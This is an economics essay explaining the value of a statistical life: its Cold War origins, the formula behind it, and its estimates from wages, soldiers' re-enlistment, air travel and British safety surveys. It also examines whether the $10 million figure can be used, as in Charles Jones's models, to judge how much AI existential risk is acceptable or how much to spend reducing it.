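# The value of a statistical life as a guide to acceptable catastrophic risk from AI

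## What the value of a statistical life measures, and how it is applied to AI

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their own risk of death. Regulators use it to decide whether a safety measure, such as a crash barrier or a limit on soot, is worth its cost, and in the United States they put it at about $10 million or more. Since 2023, economists have also applied it to artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies think that advanced systems could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. If safety has a price, it should be possible to calculate how much to spend on lowering that risk, or how much of it AI's benefits could justify. Whether it is possible depends a good deal on what the $10 million measures.

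*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example in which 100,000 people each say how much they would pay to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. The average answer is $100. If everyone's risk fell by that amount, one fewer person would die that year, on average, and the group would pay a total of 100,000 × $100, or $10 million. That total is the value of a statistical life (VSL). No one person pays the full $10 million, and no one learns whose death was averted.

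The $100 is a person's willingness to pay (WTP), the most she would give up to obtain the reduction. The corresponding measure for an added risk is willingness to accept (WTA), the least compensation she would take to bear it. To get a VSL, economists divide the sum by the size of the risk change. Since $100 ÷ 0.00001 is again $10 million, the group of 100,000 people is only a way of presenting the result. The same value could be quoted as $10 per one-in-a-million chance of death. EPA proposed a similar measure in a 2010 white paper, under the name "value of mortality risk reduction", because the older term can sound like the price of avoiding certain death. Cameron (2010), in *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life*, preferred "willingness to swap". Economists still mostly say VSL. They infer it from what people do, such as taking a riskier job for higher pay (revealed preference),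 or from what people say in surveys (stated preference).

The VSL is ordinarily used to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. A 2026 post on AI safety in the newsletter Platypus Economics uses airbags as an example. They cost American car buyers an estimated $6 billion a year and prevent roughly 5,000 deaths, or $1.2 million per death averted. That is far below a VSL of $10 million, so airbags are worth the cost. At ten times the price, they would cost $12 million per death averted and would not be.

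### From aircrews to statistical lives

EPA warns that the $10 million in its example is not what any person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. It is also not an amount that anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. Many people would refuse any amount because they would not be alive to use the money.

The value of a statistical life also differs from lost earnings, which were the usual measure of a life's value in the early 1960s. Under this "human capital" approach, an analyst added up the income a person would have earned had they lived, sometimes subtracting what they would have consumed. This puts the cost to society of a retired person's death at zero, or below zero if consumption is subtracted, and leaves out the person's own wish to go on living.

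*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the value of a statistical life to a dispute over bombers. In 1949 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for it, to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts gave no weight to the lives of aircrews and recommended large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. For years afterwards, RAND's economists worried about how to weigh the lives of crews against dollars, and whether to try.

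In 1963, Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot who wrote his dissertation under the economist Thomas Schelling, tried to infer the dollar value of a life from the Air Force's own decisions. The amount it was willing to spend on an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber implied that it valued a pilot's life at a minimum of $1.17 million to $9 million, depending on his assumptions. Carlson also noticed that pilots accepted about $2,280 a year in extra pay for the danger of the job. Dividing that pay by the added risk of death would have given a value of $491,000 to $983,000 per life, but he didn't do the calculation. In Banzhaf's reading, Carlson thought that agencies weigh lives while individuals weigh risks, and saw no reason to convert one into the other.

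Schelling introduced the term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) in a 1968 essay. He wrote that he was discussing a statistical death, not a particular one, and that the people who may die should judge what a lower risk is worth. Jones-Lee (1974) then formalized the idea in *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury*. Banzhaf regards the VSL as a middle ground, because policymakers want to know the value of lives saved and economists can measure only the value of small changes in risk, which the term lets them use in its place. This substitution does little harm when the policy concerns airbags, but it is much more questionable when the policy concerns everybody's life at once.

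### The formula

Suppose a person has wealth *w* and survives the coming period with probability *p*. Her utility is *u*(*w*) if she lives and *b*(*w*) if she dies and leaves the wealth to others (*b* for bequest). Her expected utility is *p*·*u*(*w*) + (1 − *p*)·*b*(*w*).

Now let her buy a slightly higher chance of survival. Per unit of probability, she gains *u*(*w*) − *b*(*w*). Each dollar she pays costs her *p*·*u*′(*w*) + (1 − *p*)·*b*′(*w*), where the primes mark the utility of one more dollar in each case. The most she will pay is the price at which gain and cost are equal. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, write that price as

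VSL = [*u*(*w*) − *b*(*w*)] / [*p*·*u*′(*w*) + (1 − *p*)·*b*′(*w*)]

The numerator is the utility gap between being alive and being dead. The denominator is the expected marginal utility of wealth, which is what one more dollar is worth to her, averaged over the two ways the period can end. A VSL of $10 million means that the gap is ten million times the value of one extra dollar. The gap is therefore larger than the value of having ten million extra dollars, because each further dollar is worth less than the one before.

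Economists usually assume that people prefer life to death at any level of wealth, get more from a dollar alive than dead, and do not like financial risk for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the VSL rises with wealth, because a richer person has more to lose by dying and misses each dollar less. It also rises with the danger a person already faces, which economists call the dead-anyway effect. For example, *b* is zero for someone who cares nothing about bequests. If her chance of surviving falls from near certainty to one half, the denominator halves and her VSL doubles, because she is less likely to be alive to spend the money she keeps.

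The formula for a person's VSL includes nothing about other people. Adler and colleagues show that the sum of VSLs across a population is the same whether people's risks are independent or they all live or die together.

The formula also holds only for very small changes in risk. In Jones-Lee's theory, a person's WTP for any risk reduction is lower than her WTA for an increase of the same size. As the change shrinks, WTP and WTA per unit of risk converge, and the value they converge to is the VSL. Economists call a risk marginal if it is small enough that WTP is nearly proportional to it.

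### Utility, and the constant that makes life worth living

For airbags nobody needs to know the shape of *u*. For AI it matters a lot, because the models weigh survival against gains in consumption far larger than any living person has experienced. The calculations that matter most here come from Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who works on long-run growth. (He is now on leave at Anthropic, an AI developer; Platypus Economics notes that he wrote both of the papers in question before the move.)

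Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, a standard choice in macroeconomics. With *c* for a year's consumption,

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ) if γ is not 1

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + log *c* if γ = 1

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast the value of an extra dollar of consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, that value falls to half its previous level if gamma is 1 (log utility), a quarter if gamma is 2, and an eighth if gamma is 3.

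The constant *ū* matters in Jones's 2023 model because one of the outcomes is death, to which he assigns a utility of zero. In most economic problems, such a constant would be added equally to every outcome and change no choice. With gamma at 2, the second term of the formula is −1/*c*, which is negative at every level of consumption, so without *ū* the people in the model would prefer death however rich they were. Jones adds *ū* to make life better than death, and he sets its size so that the model reproduces the observed value of life. The VSL, estimated from small everyday risks, thus determines how much better than death an ordinary year of life is in the model.

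### Two ratios

To make that match, Jones needs the value of a year of life in units of consumption, *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / [*u*′(*c*)·*c*]. This is the VSL fraction for a single year, with the utility of death set to zero and survival almost certain, divided by that year's consumption. As a rough estimate, a 40-year-old with a VSL of $10 million might live 40 more years, so each year is worth about $250,000. Annual consumption per person is around $40,000 in the 2023 paper. Dividing the two gives a little over 6, and Jones uses 6. This life-year ratio means that the average American values a year of life at about six times what she consumes in it.

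If today's consumption counts as 1, a ratio of 6 requires *ū* to be 6 under log utility and 7 when gamma is 2. Both cases give a year of life a utility of 6 today, but they differ as consumption grows. Under log utility, the utility of a year can rise without limit, while with gamma at 2 it can never exceed *ū*, which is 7. Doubling consumption raises the life-year ratio from 6 to about 6.7 under log utility, but to 13 with gamma at 2.

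The other ratio, the remaining-life ratio, compares the value of a person's whole remaining life with one year of consumption. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, divides the same $10 million by US consumption per person in 2023, which he puts at $56,000. The result is that an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption by this measure.

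Multiplying the life-year ratio of 6 by 40 years gives 240, not the remaining-life ratio of 180, because the first ratio uses consumption of $40,000 and the second, from a different paper, uses $56,000. With $56,000 the life-year ratio would be about 4.5, and with $40,000 the remaining-life ratio would be 250. The difference matters because a lower ratio places less value on survival relative to consumption and so makes risking it look more acceptable. Each ratio should therefore be used with the model that Jones built around it.

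### One percent of $10 million

The step from here to AI takes one line of arithmetic. If the VSL is $10 million, then avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

to each person. US GDP per person is about $85,000, so the sum is more than the average American's share of everything the country produces in a year. The 1 percent is a benchmark that Jones considers reasonable for the next two decades, not a measurement. Speaking to Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, he explained the reasoning in the same plain way: if you value a life at $10 million, you would pay 1 percent of that to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing it.

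The comparison with GDP sounds more alarming than it should, because GDP covers one year while the $100,000 is the price of protecting all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years. Jones suggests that if the danger occurs once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 percent of income annually could be appropriate. That range doesn't account for how effective the spending is, and spending that didn't reduce the risk would not be worthwhile at any VSL.

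In the 2025 paper, Jones takes it for granted that AI will arrive and uses the $100,000 to work out how much a country should spend on making it safer. In the 2023 paper, he had asked how much risk AI's benefits could justify. If the technology raised growth to something like 10 percent a year but might also kill everyone, when should people go ahead and when should they stop? Both answers rest on the VSL, which raises the question of whether a number drawn from tiny individual risks can be used for these purposes.

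The 1 percent risk in Jones's case is 1,000 times the risk in EPA's example, and the calculation multiplies the $100 by the same factor. EPA describes the risk reductions from its own regulations as ranging up to 1 in 1,000 a year, a tenth of the risk in Jones's case. Most people could find $100 without much trouble, but $100,000 is nearly two years of average consumption, and each dollar matters more to people as they give up more of them. The pattern of deaths also differs. In EPA's example, one more or one fewer person dies among 100,000, and the rest survive. Extinction is a common-fate risk, one that kills everyone together or no one, so the expected toll of 1 percent of the population is an outcome that can never occur.

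## What people's choices about jobs, products and travel reveal

Most estimates of the VSL come from the labour market. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe jobs that are otherwise alike, and economists treat the difference as the price of the danger. Suppose workers will take a job with an extra 1-in-25,000 chance of death each year if it pays $400 more a year. Dividing the $400 by the added risk gives a VSL of $10 million. Economists can't observe the danger premium directly, so they have to separate it from everything else that affects pay.

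### From wages to a VSL

Researchers take a large sample of workers and match each one to the rate of fatal injuries in her occupation or industry. They then fit an equation of the form

wage = α + β × risk + controls + error

where the controls are other things that affect pay, such as education, experience and region. If the wage is hourly and the risk is in deaths per 100,000 workers a year, β is the extra hourly pay that goes with one more death per 100,000. With 2,000 working hours in a year,

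VSL = β × 2,000 × 100,000

If β is 5 cents an hour for each extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. In the example above, the extra risk of 1 in 25,000 is 4 in 100,000, so the riskier job pays 20 cents an hour more, or $400 a year. Economists call this the hedonic wage method. Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, generally prefers it to surveys because it combines good wage data with objective risk data and reflects jobs that workers actually took.

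The estimate depends heavily on the controls. Roofing is dangerous, but it is also hot, heavy work, and it injures many more people than it kills. If the equation leaves out heat, strain and non-fatal injuries, β will include some of the pay for them, and the VSL will come out too high. Mrozek and Taylor (2002), in one of the research syntheses that Banzhaf reviews, recommend controlling for non-fatal injuries, other job features, occupation, union membership and location, and using after-tax wages.

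### Skill, perception and sorting

Researchers can't observe every trait of workers and jobs that affects wages. Capable workers may give up some of the pay they could earn in exchange for safety, which makes the wage premium for danger look smaller than it is. If the data omit other unpleasant features of dangerous jobs, the premium looks larger than it is. Researchers can remove the effect of workers' fixed traits by following the same people from job to job, or they can study changes in risk that are unrelated to who the workers are. Lee and Taylor (2019) took the second approach, using randomly assigned federal safety inspections, and estimated a VSL of $8.5 million to $10.6 million, according to *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021).

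The method also assumes that workers know the risks. If roofers think their job is half as dangerous as it is, their pay will compensate them for only half the danger, and the estimated VSL will be half what it would be if they knew the true risk. Even researchers have had trouble measuring job risk. Mrozek and Taylor's central estimate was $3.7 million with fatality data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and $6.5 million with data from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Newer studies mostly use a more reliable census of fatal occupational injuries, but this doesn't necessarily mean that workers are better informed.

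Better data would not remove the problem of sorting. In the model that Thaler and Rosen published in 1976, on which the wage method rests, the workers who mind danger least end up in the riskiest jobs because they ask for the least extra pay. Suppose roofing pays $400 more than clerical work. The roofer thought that was enough, but the clerk might have turned roofing down because she wanted $2,000 more. A regression comparing their wages gives $400, which doesn't reflect what the clerk would have wanted.

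As Greenberg and colleagues point out, the rate at which pay rises with job risk is an average over an unknown number of types of worker, each at the level of risk they chose. It cannot show how much any one of them would have to be paid to accept a much larger risk. This may not matter much for job safety rules, because they protect the people in dangerous jobs. But an extinction risk from AI would also fall on people who chose safe jobs, such as clerks, and they could not avoid it by choosing a different job.

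### Publication bias and the main American estimates

Small samples give noisy estimates, and a noisy estimate has to be large to be statistically significant. If authors and journals favour significant results, published estimates will be too high on average. In *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi tested for this bias in 818 US estimates from 42 studies. Without selection, the size of an estimate should be unrelated to its standard error. He therefore included the standard error in a regression explaining the estimates, then removed its effect to predict what the estimates would be without selection.

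The corrected mean was $6.7 million. It fell to $4.7 million when Viscusi kept only one "best" estimate per study, limited the sample to studies that used the fatality census, and adjusted for good practice. Banzhaf lists two other values from the same paper, $3.9 million and $12.3 million. (These and the other American figures here are in 2019 dollars unless stated otherwise.) Evidently, a careful analyst can arrive at values that differ by a factor of three from the same evidence.

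Researchers can also introduce selection when they combine the studies. Kochi and colleagues (2006) left out negative estimates because nobody's true VSL is below zero, but they kept the very high ones. Noisy estimates of a positive number will sometimes be negative, so leaving out only those pushes the result up. Putting them back lowered the central figure by 24 percent.

Banzhaf responded to the disagreement by combining the syntheses. He gave equal weight to four of them and double weight to Viscusi's, the most recent, then sampled repeatedly from the resulting mixture. The mean VSL was $8.0 million in 2019 dollars, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $2.4 million to $14.0 million. Consumer prices rose by a little over a fifth between 2019 and 2024, so the mean is close to $10 million in 2024 dollars. Two of the syntheses include some survey studies, so the figure isn't based only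 on workers' actual choices. When Banzhaf weighted the syntheses equally and added two government reviews, the mean rose to $8.9 million.

Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) argue in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life* that taking the median of widely divergent results creates an illusion of scientific consensus and hides how unreliable the estimates are. Banzhaf doesn't hide this, since he publishes the spread and calls his weights subjective. But the objection does apply when someone later uses the $8 million or $10 million figure without the interval.

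Consumer choices offer a partial check on estimates from wages. Economists have studied what people pay for safer cars, and whether they use seatbelts and bicycle helmets and replace the batteries in smoke detectors. But researchers have to guess how long it takes to fasten a belt, for example, and what that time is worth, so most syntheses leave such studies out. Rohlfs and colleagues (2015) used a better source of variation, changes to airbag regulations, and their median estimates, which Greenberg and colleagues report, were $10.6 million to $13.0 million. Together with Lee and Taylor's work on inspections, this is some reason to think that $10 million isn't just an artefact of badly controlled wage regressions, at least for American civilians.

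### Soldiers and air travellers

Greenberg and colleagues got a very different estimate from studying about 430,000 US Army soldiers who reached the end of their first term between 2002 and 2010 and had to decide whether to re-enlist. The Army offered lump-sum bonuses that varied by occupation and changed at irregular intervals, and soldiers could not negotiate them. Death rates also varied widely, because the period runs from peacetime through the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For infantrymen, the four-year death rate rose from 3.5 per 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 per 1,000 in 2007.

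An extra $1,000 in bonus pay raised the probability that a soldier would re-enlist by 0.46 percentage points. An extra death per 1,000 soldiers over four years lowered it by about 0.26 points. So it took about $565 (0.26 ÷ 0.46 × $1,000) to make up for a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $565,000. Across the study's specifications, the average VSL was generally between $500,000 and $900,000, less than a tenth of the usual civilian figures.

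This study handles several of the weaknesses of wage regressions unusually well. All the soldiers have the same employer, detailed controls barely change the result, and soldiers have good reason to know the death rates. The most natural explanation for the low figure is that everyone in the sample had already volunteered for the Army. The soldiers' youth explains some of the gap, but not most of it. Aldy and Viscusi (2008), using civilian job risks, put the VSL at $4.6 million at age 18, a peak of $10.6 million at 46, and $6.9 million at 62. The soldiers' low pay, about $30,000 a year, will account for some more of the gap.

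Men within the Army also sort into occupations by their willingness to accept risk. At the same expected risk of 8 deaths per 1,000 over four years, the VSL was $370,000 for men in combat occupations and $2.8 million for men in other occupations.

The study also gives a rare view of how the VSL changes as the risk grows. For men in combat occupations it was:

| Expected deaths per 1,000 over four years | VSL |
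|---|---|
| 1 | $180,000 |
| 8 | $370,000 |
| 24 | $2.02 million |

The dead-anyway effect is too small to explain this increase. Over that range the chance of survival falls only from 99.9 to 97.6 percent, which would raise the VSL by about 2 percent, but the estimates rise elevenfold. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, since the last row is at the 98th percentile of the risks these men faced. Still, the increase is evidence that people ask for more money per unit of risk as their total risk rises. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that applying the average VSL to everyone would understate soldiers' losses from the wartime rise in deaths by 40 percent.

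Travel provides evidence from a much poorer setting. León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, inferred the VSL from how people travelling to and from Sierra Leone's international airport traded off cost against the risk of dying on the way. Africans and non-Africans faced the same choice, which removes many of the differences that spoil comparisons between countries. The average VSL was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others. An earlier version of the paper, *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life* (León and Miguel, 2013), found that earnings could largely account for this difference. People who fly are rarely the poorest in a country, so the value for a typical Sierra Leonean could well be lower.

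### Rich and poor, then and now

Economists summarise the effect of income with an elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1, the VSL is a constant multiple of income. Below 1 it lags behind income, and above 1 it outruns it. Small differences in this number matter little over a few years, but a great deal between rich and poor countries or over a long period of growth. Starting from a VSL of $10 million at today's US income, the arithmetic is:

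| Income elasticity | VSL at one tenth of US income | VSL at ten times US income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.2 million | $32 million |
| 1.0 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 1.5 | $320,000 | $320 million |

Researchers have defended the income elasticity in every row. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, compared studies from around the world and estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. More recent comparisons between countries, by Viscusi and Masterman among others, suggest about 1.0, with higher elasticities for poorer countries. Costa and Kahn (2004) followed the United States from 1940 to 1980 and estimated about 1.5. In a 2013 draft, León and Miguel reported 1.77 for the Sierra Leone travellers.

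The long-run estimates may tend to be higher partly because a person's income in one year is a poor guide to her lifetime resources. Someone having an unusually good year probably won't pay much more for safety, and someone between jobs won't pay much less, so comparing people by current income makes the VSL look less sensitive to income than it is. Over forty years of national growth, by contrast, nearly everyone's lifetime resources go up. Comparisons between studies are also complicated by methods that vary along with incomes, and a long time series reflects everything else that changed, including medicine, family size and attitudes to danger. Banzhaf regards the relationship between the two kinds of estimate as an open question.

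He also reports that researchers are settling on 1.0 as a rule of thumb. One of his reasons is that the income elasticities of everything people buy, weighted by spending, must average 1. That makes 1.0 a sensible default, but it isn't evidence about safety specifically. Most poor countries have little direct evidence to check it against. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, note that the vast majority of countries have no reliable estimates, so analysts take a value measured elsewhere and scale it by income.

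Courard-Hauri and Lauer argue in *Taking “All Men Are Created Equal” Seriously* that the VSL is lower in poor countries because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, not because people there care less about living. The VSL formula divides the difference in value between life and death by the value of an extra dollar, so a poor person has a lower VSL even if that difference is just as large for her. This makes it awkward to add up national VSLs to price a risk to the whole world.

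The elasticity matters for the AI models because in Jones's utility function it is slightly larger than gamma, and gamma strongly affects how much extinction risk the models allow.

### Living standards inferred from the VSL

If the VSL rises as life gets better, it should be possible to use the VSL to measure how much life has improved. Trammell and Jones (2026) do this for the United States since 1940 in *When GDP Misleads*. They argue that GDP handles new goods badly. Nathan Rothschild was the richest man in the world in the 1830s, but he died of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics could probably cure today. More of the goods that existed then would not have helped him.

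The method begins with the VSL as the expected utility of a person's remaining life, *W*, divided by the marginal utility of a dollar, *U*′. Rearranging gives

*W* = VSL × *U*′

No one can observe *U*′, but interest rates contain information about how it changes. If savings earn an interest rate *i* and people discount future utility at a rate ρ (rho), they will save up to the point where the marginal utility of a dollar falls by *i* − ρ a year. So

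growth of *W* = growth of VSL + ρ − *i*

This method doesn't require a price index or a list of the goods people buy. In a preliminary version from March 2026, Trammell and Jones put the growth of the VSL from 1940 to 2024 at 6.0 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, ρ at 1 percent and the interest rate at 4.7 percent. Lifetime utility then grows by 2.3 percent a year (6.0 + 1 − 4.7), which multiplies it by about seven over 84 years. If the VSL instead rose in proportion to income, the factor is about five. The conventional method, which applies a fixed utility function to consumption growth, gives roughly a doubling.

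The result is interesting but fragile, as they acknowledge. An error of one percentage point in the interest rate, compounded over 84 years, changes the answer by a factor of 2.3. If the correct rate is 4 points above the Treasury bill rate, rather than the 1 point they assume, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940, which is hard to believe. Lifetime utility also follows an odd pattern by decade, growing by 10.1 percent a year in the 1940s and 7.4 percent in the 1960s, then declining by 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024.

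That decline may be an artefact of the data. The values up to 1980 are Costa and Kahn's estimates for men aged 18 to 30. The 2024 value is the Department of Transportation's $13.7 million, which comes from different methods and is not broken down by age or sex. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an earlier account of the idea, Trammell worried that extending the series in this way would not be very informative.

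The VSL tracks the utility of life relative to death, so it may have risen because people have become more averse to death, not because their lives have improved. Trammell suggests, for instance, that they may have stopped believing in heaven. They may also have come to see the same jobs as more dangerous. He treats the finding as slight evidence for each of several explanations, including faster growth in wellbeing, and that seems about right to me.

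If new goods do explain much of it, new goods from AI could raise or lower the VSL. In Jones's 2023 model with gamma at 2, the utility of a year of life has a fixed ceiling. New kinds of goods could raise that ceiling, which would make AI's benefits larger than the model allows. According to Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, Trammell and Jones expect that benefits of AI which GDP misses may appear in the VSL. But Trammell points out that some new goods could raise the value of an extra dollar more than the value of being alive. The VSL would then fall, and people would become less cautious as they grew richer.

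### The risks behind the numbers

For an average American facing a small risk, a VSL anywhere from about $2.5 million to $14 million is defensible, and $10 million is well within that range. If it were legitimate to scale these values up in proportion to the risk, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $25,000 to $140,000 per person. Using the soldiers' average VSL, it would be worth $5,000 to $9,000, but there is no good reason to value everyone's risk by the choices of people who volunteered for the Army.

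Multiplying the VSL by a risk of 1 percent extrapolates far beyond most of the data. Mrozek and Taylor treat 1 in 10,000 a year as a representative job risk, which is a hundredth of that. Only the soldiers faced risks on the scale that Jones considers (about 2.5 percent over four years for infantrymen in 2007), and in the study of soldiers the VSL rose steeply with the risk.

All of these people also took individual risks, in a world that would carry on if they died. A roofer's family may receive workers' compensation and life insurance if she dies, so she can accept less danger pay. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive such compensation. The labour market could not price the risk of extinction even in principle, because a worker who turned down a job would be just as exposed to it as one who took it.

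## What people say in surveys about deadly, catastrophic and AI risks

In a survey, researchers can ask about a danger that no wage or price reflects, including one that everybody would share. They describe the danger and ask people what they would pay to reduce it. Economists call this contingent valuation because the answers are contingent on a hypothetical situation.

British transport officials have relied on such surveys since the 1980s. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, describe how well they worked, and Jones-Lee ran several of them himself. In 1982, interviewers questioned a representative sample of 1,103 people. One question concerned a car safety feature. The average risk of dying in a road accident was then 10 in 100,000 a year, and people said what they would pay for a feature that lowered their own risk by 2 in 100,000.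 The mean answer works out at about £44, so

VSL = £44.20 ÷ 0.00002 = £2.21 million

in 1982 prices.

A choice experiment estimates the VSL less directly. Each person sees a series of pairs, such as two cars that differ in price and in the risk of a fatal crash, and picks one from each pair. Researchers then use a statistical model to estimate how much weight people give to price and to risk. If people value a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 as much as a £20 price cut, the VSL is £2 million. People find choosing easier than naming a sum, but they still don't have to pay for what they choose.

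### Whether people pay more for more safety

For small risks, willingness to pay should be nearly proportional to the size of the risk reduction. Economists call a check of this a scope test. The 1982 survey included one by asking everyone about two sizes of reduction, both for the car and for a coach journey abroad. For the coach journey, people could pay extra to travel with a safer company.

| Question | Reduction in risk | Mean WTP | Implied VSL |
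|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 4 in 100,000 | £64 | £1.60 million |
| Coach | 7 in 100,000 | £97 | £1.39 million |
| Car | 2 in 100,000 | £44 | £2.21 million |
| Car | 5 in 100,000 | £60 | £1.21 million |

In the car question, people would pay only 37 percent more for a risk reduction two and a half times as large, so the implied VSL nearly halves. The median answer for the coach was about £50 for either reduction, while for the car it rose from about £15 to £25. Excluding people who answered zero, over a third of the sample gave the same amount for both reductions in both questions.

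A 1991 survey about non-fatal injuries had the same problem. Tripling the reduction in the risk of a serious injury raised mean willingness to pay by only about 20 percent. Taken literally, the answers also implied that preventing six injuries that heal within a few months was worth more than preventing one death, which Jones-Lee and Spackman call "simply not credible".

*On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation* (Beattie, Covey and colleagues, 1998) describes research from the mid-1990s in which people discussed the issues in small groups before their interviews. The extra time to think did not reduce their insensitivity to scope. The researchers then dropped the probabilities and asked what each household would pay for a local road scheme that would prevent a stated number of deaths and injuries. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, this made the insensitivity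 somewhat worse.

That failure matters for AI because nobody can buy a lower risk of extinction just for themselves. Any survey about that risk would have to ask about a benefit that everyone shares, as the road scheme question did. A pilot study of 120 people in 1980 had gone well on the whole, but its designers had doubts about only one question, which also concerned a local scheme that would protect all the residents.

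A low answer about AI would therefore be hard to interpret. If people said they would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of extinction, the implied VSL would be $100,000, a hundredth of the usual figure. They might care that little about the risk, or they might consider $1,000 a decent sum to spend on safety, whatever the risk.

### Paying for safety and being paid for danger

By 1997 the researchers had stopped asking people to trade money directly against a small risk of death and instead split the question in two. First they described an injury that meant two weeks in hospital and a full recovery after 18 months. They asked 167 people how much they would pay for a certain and complete cure, and how much compensation they would need to suffer the injury for certain. Then they asked people to imagine that they would die without treatment and to choose between two treatments. One carried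 a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and would otherwise leave them with that injury. The other carried a higher risk of death but would otherwise make them healthy again within days. The higher risk at which a person found the two treatments equally good shows how much worse they consider death than the injury.

For the median respondent, that risk was 1.2 percent, which makes death about 90 times as bad as the injury. Multiplying each person's ratio by their money value for the injury gives their VSL. Without the two most extreme answers, the mean VSL was £1.03 million or £1.26 million, depending on the utility function, and the median was below £500,000. The means also leave out 16 people who would accept no extra risk of death, because their answers imply an infinite VSL.

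The first pair of questions produced the more troubling result. People would pay £5,258 on average to be cured but wanted £33,746 to suffer the injury, more than six times as much. The medians were £3,000 and £10,000. In theory, willingness to accept (WTA) can exceed willingness to pay (WTP) when the change is large, but the gap should be far smaller for a person of ordinary wealth. With log utility, a person who gave the two average answers would have to have total wealth of about £6,200 and be willing to spend most of it on the cure. Most people seem to regard accepting money for an injury as a different kind of transaction from paying for a cure.

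Jones-Lee and Spackman think the gap between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept helps to explain why the American VSL was about twice the British one. The American figure comes mostly from wage premiums, which are payments that workers accept for danger. For AI, the right measure depends on whether a risk is being reduced or imposed. A government that funds safety research is paying to lower its citizens' risk, so WTP is the natural measure. A company that builds a dangerous system adds to the risk of people who haven't agreed to it, and it seems fairer to ask what they would accept as compensation. If the 1997 ratio carried over, that amount would be several times their WTP.

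### One disaster or many separate deaths

Many people assume that the public minds thirty deaths in one accident more than thirty deaths in thirty separate accidents. In 1994 British Rail valued preventing a death at £715,330 in ordinary accidents, the same as on the roads, and at £2 million where a risk affected large numbers of people who had little control over it. The higher figure, about 2.8 times the ordinary one, came from the judgement of people with long experience of safety decisions. It accounted for dread, blame and lack of control as well as the number of deaths.

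After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned the research that Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) report in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*. In early 1994, they questioned 30 groups of six to eight people who used both the Underground and cars. Of the 222 people who answered, 67 percent disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate ones, and 20 percent agreed. Participants then chose between two schemes that would cost the same and save the same number of lives, one by preventing large accidents and the other by preventing small ones. Only 23 percent preferred to prevent the large accidents, while 46 percent preferred to prevent the small ones and 31 percent considered the schemes equally good.

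The researchers then changed the number of small accidents prevented until each person thought the two schemes were equally good. On average, a death in a large accident counted 0.98 times as much as a death in a small one. Jones-Lee and his colleagues later decided they had averaged the answers badly. Suppose half of a group values A at twice B and the other half values B at twice A. The average ratio of A to B is then 1.25, and so is the average ratio of B to A, so each appears to be worth more than the other, even though the group is evenly split. With a method that avoids this problem, a death in a large accident counted 0.79 times as much as a death in a small one.

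Jones-Lee and Loomes found a premium for Underground safety over road safety, which they attributed entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility. The better averaging method also reduced that premium, from 51 percent to 16 percent.

Later surveys are a little more favourable to the idea of a catastrophe premium. *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety* (Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 2002) reports a 1998 survey that compared rail and fire safety with road safety. Only 20 percent of the 130 respondents thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail first. Shortly afterwards, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received heavy press coverage, but when the researchers repeated the exercise with new respondents, the share rose only to 23 percent. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey,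 Robinson and colleagues, 2010) describes two much larger surveys from 2006 that did find a premium. A death in a major collision counted 1.18 times as much as the death of a single passenger, and a death in a tunnel fire 1.11 times. Blame mattered much more than scale, with the death of a drunk passenger who fell off the platform counting a third as much as that of a sober one behaving responsibly.

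Dread had surprisingly little effect on the values. People dread a rail accident much more than a road accident but will not pay much more to avoid it, perhaps because they know it's very unlikely.

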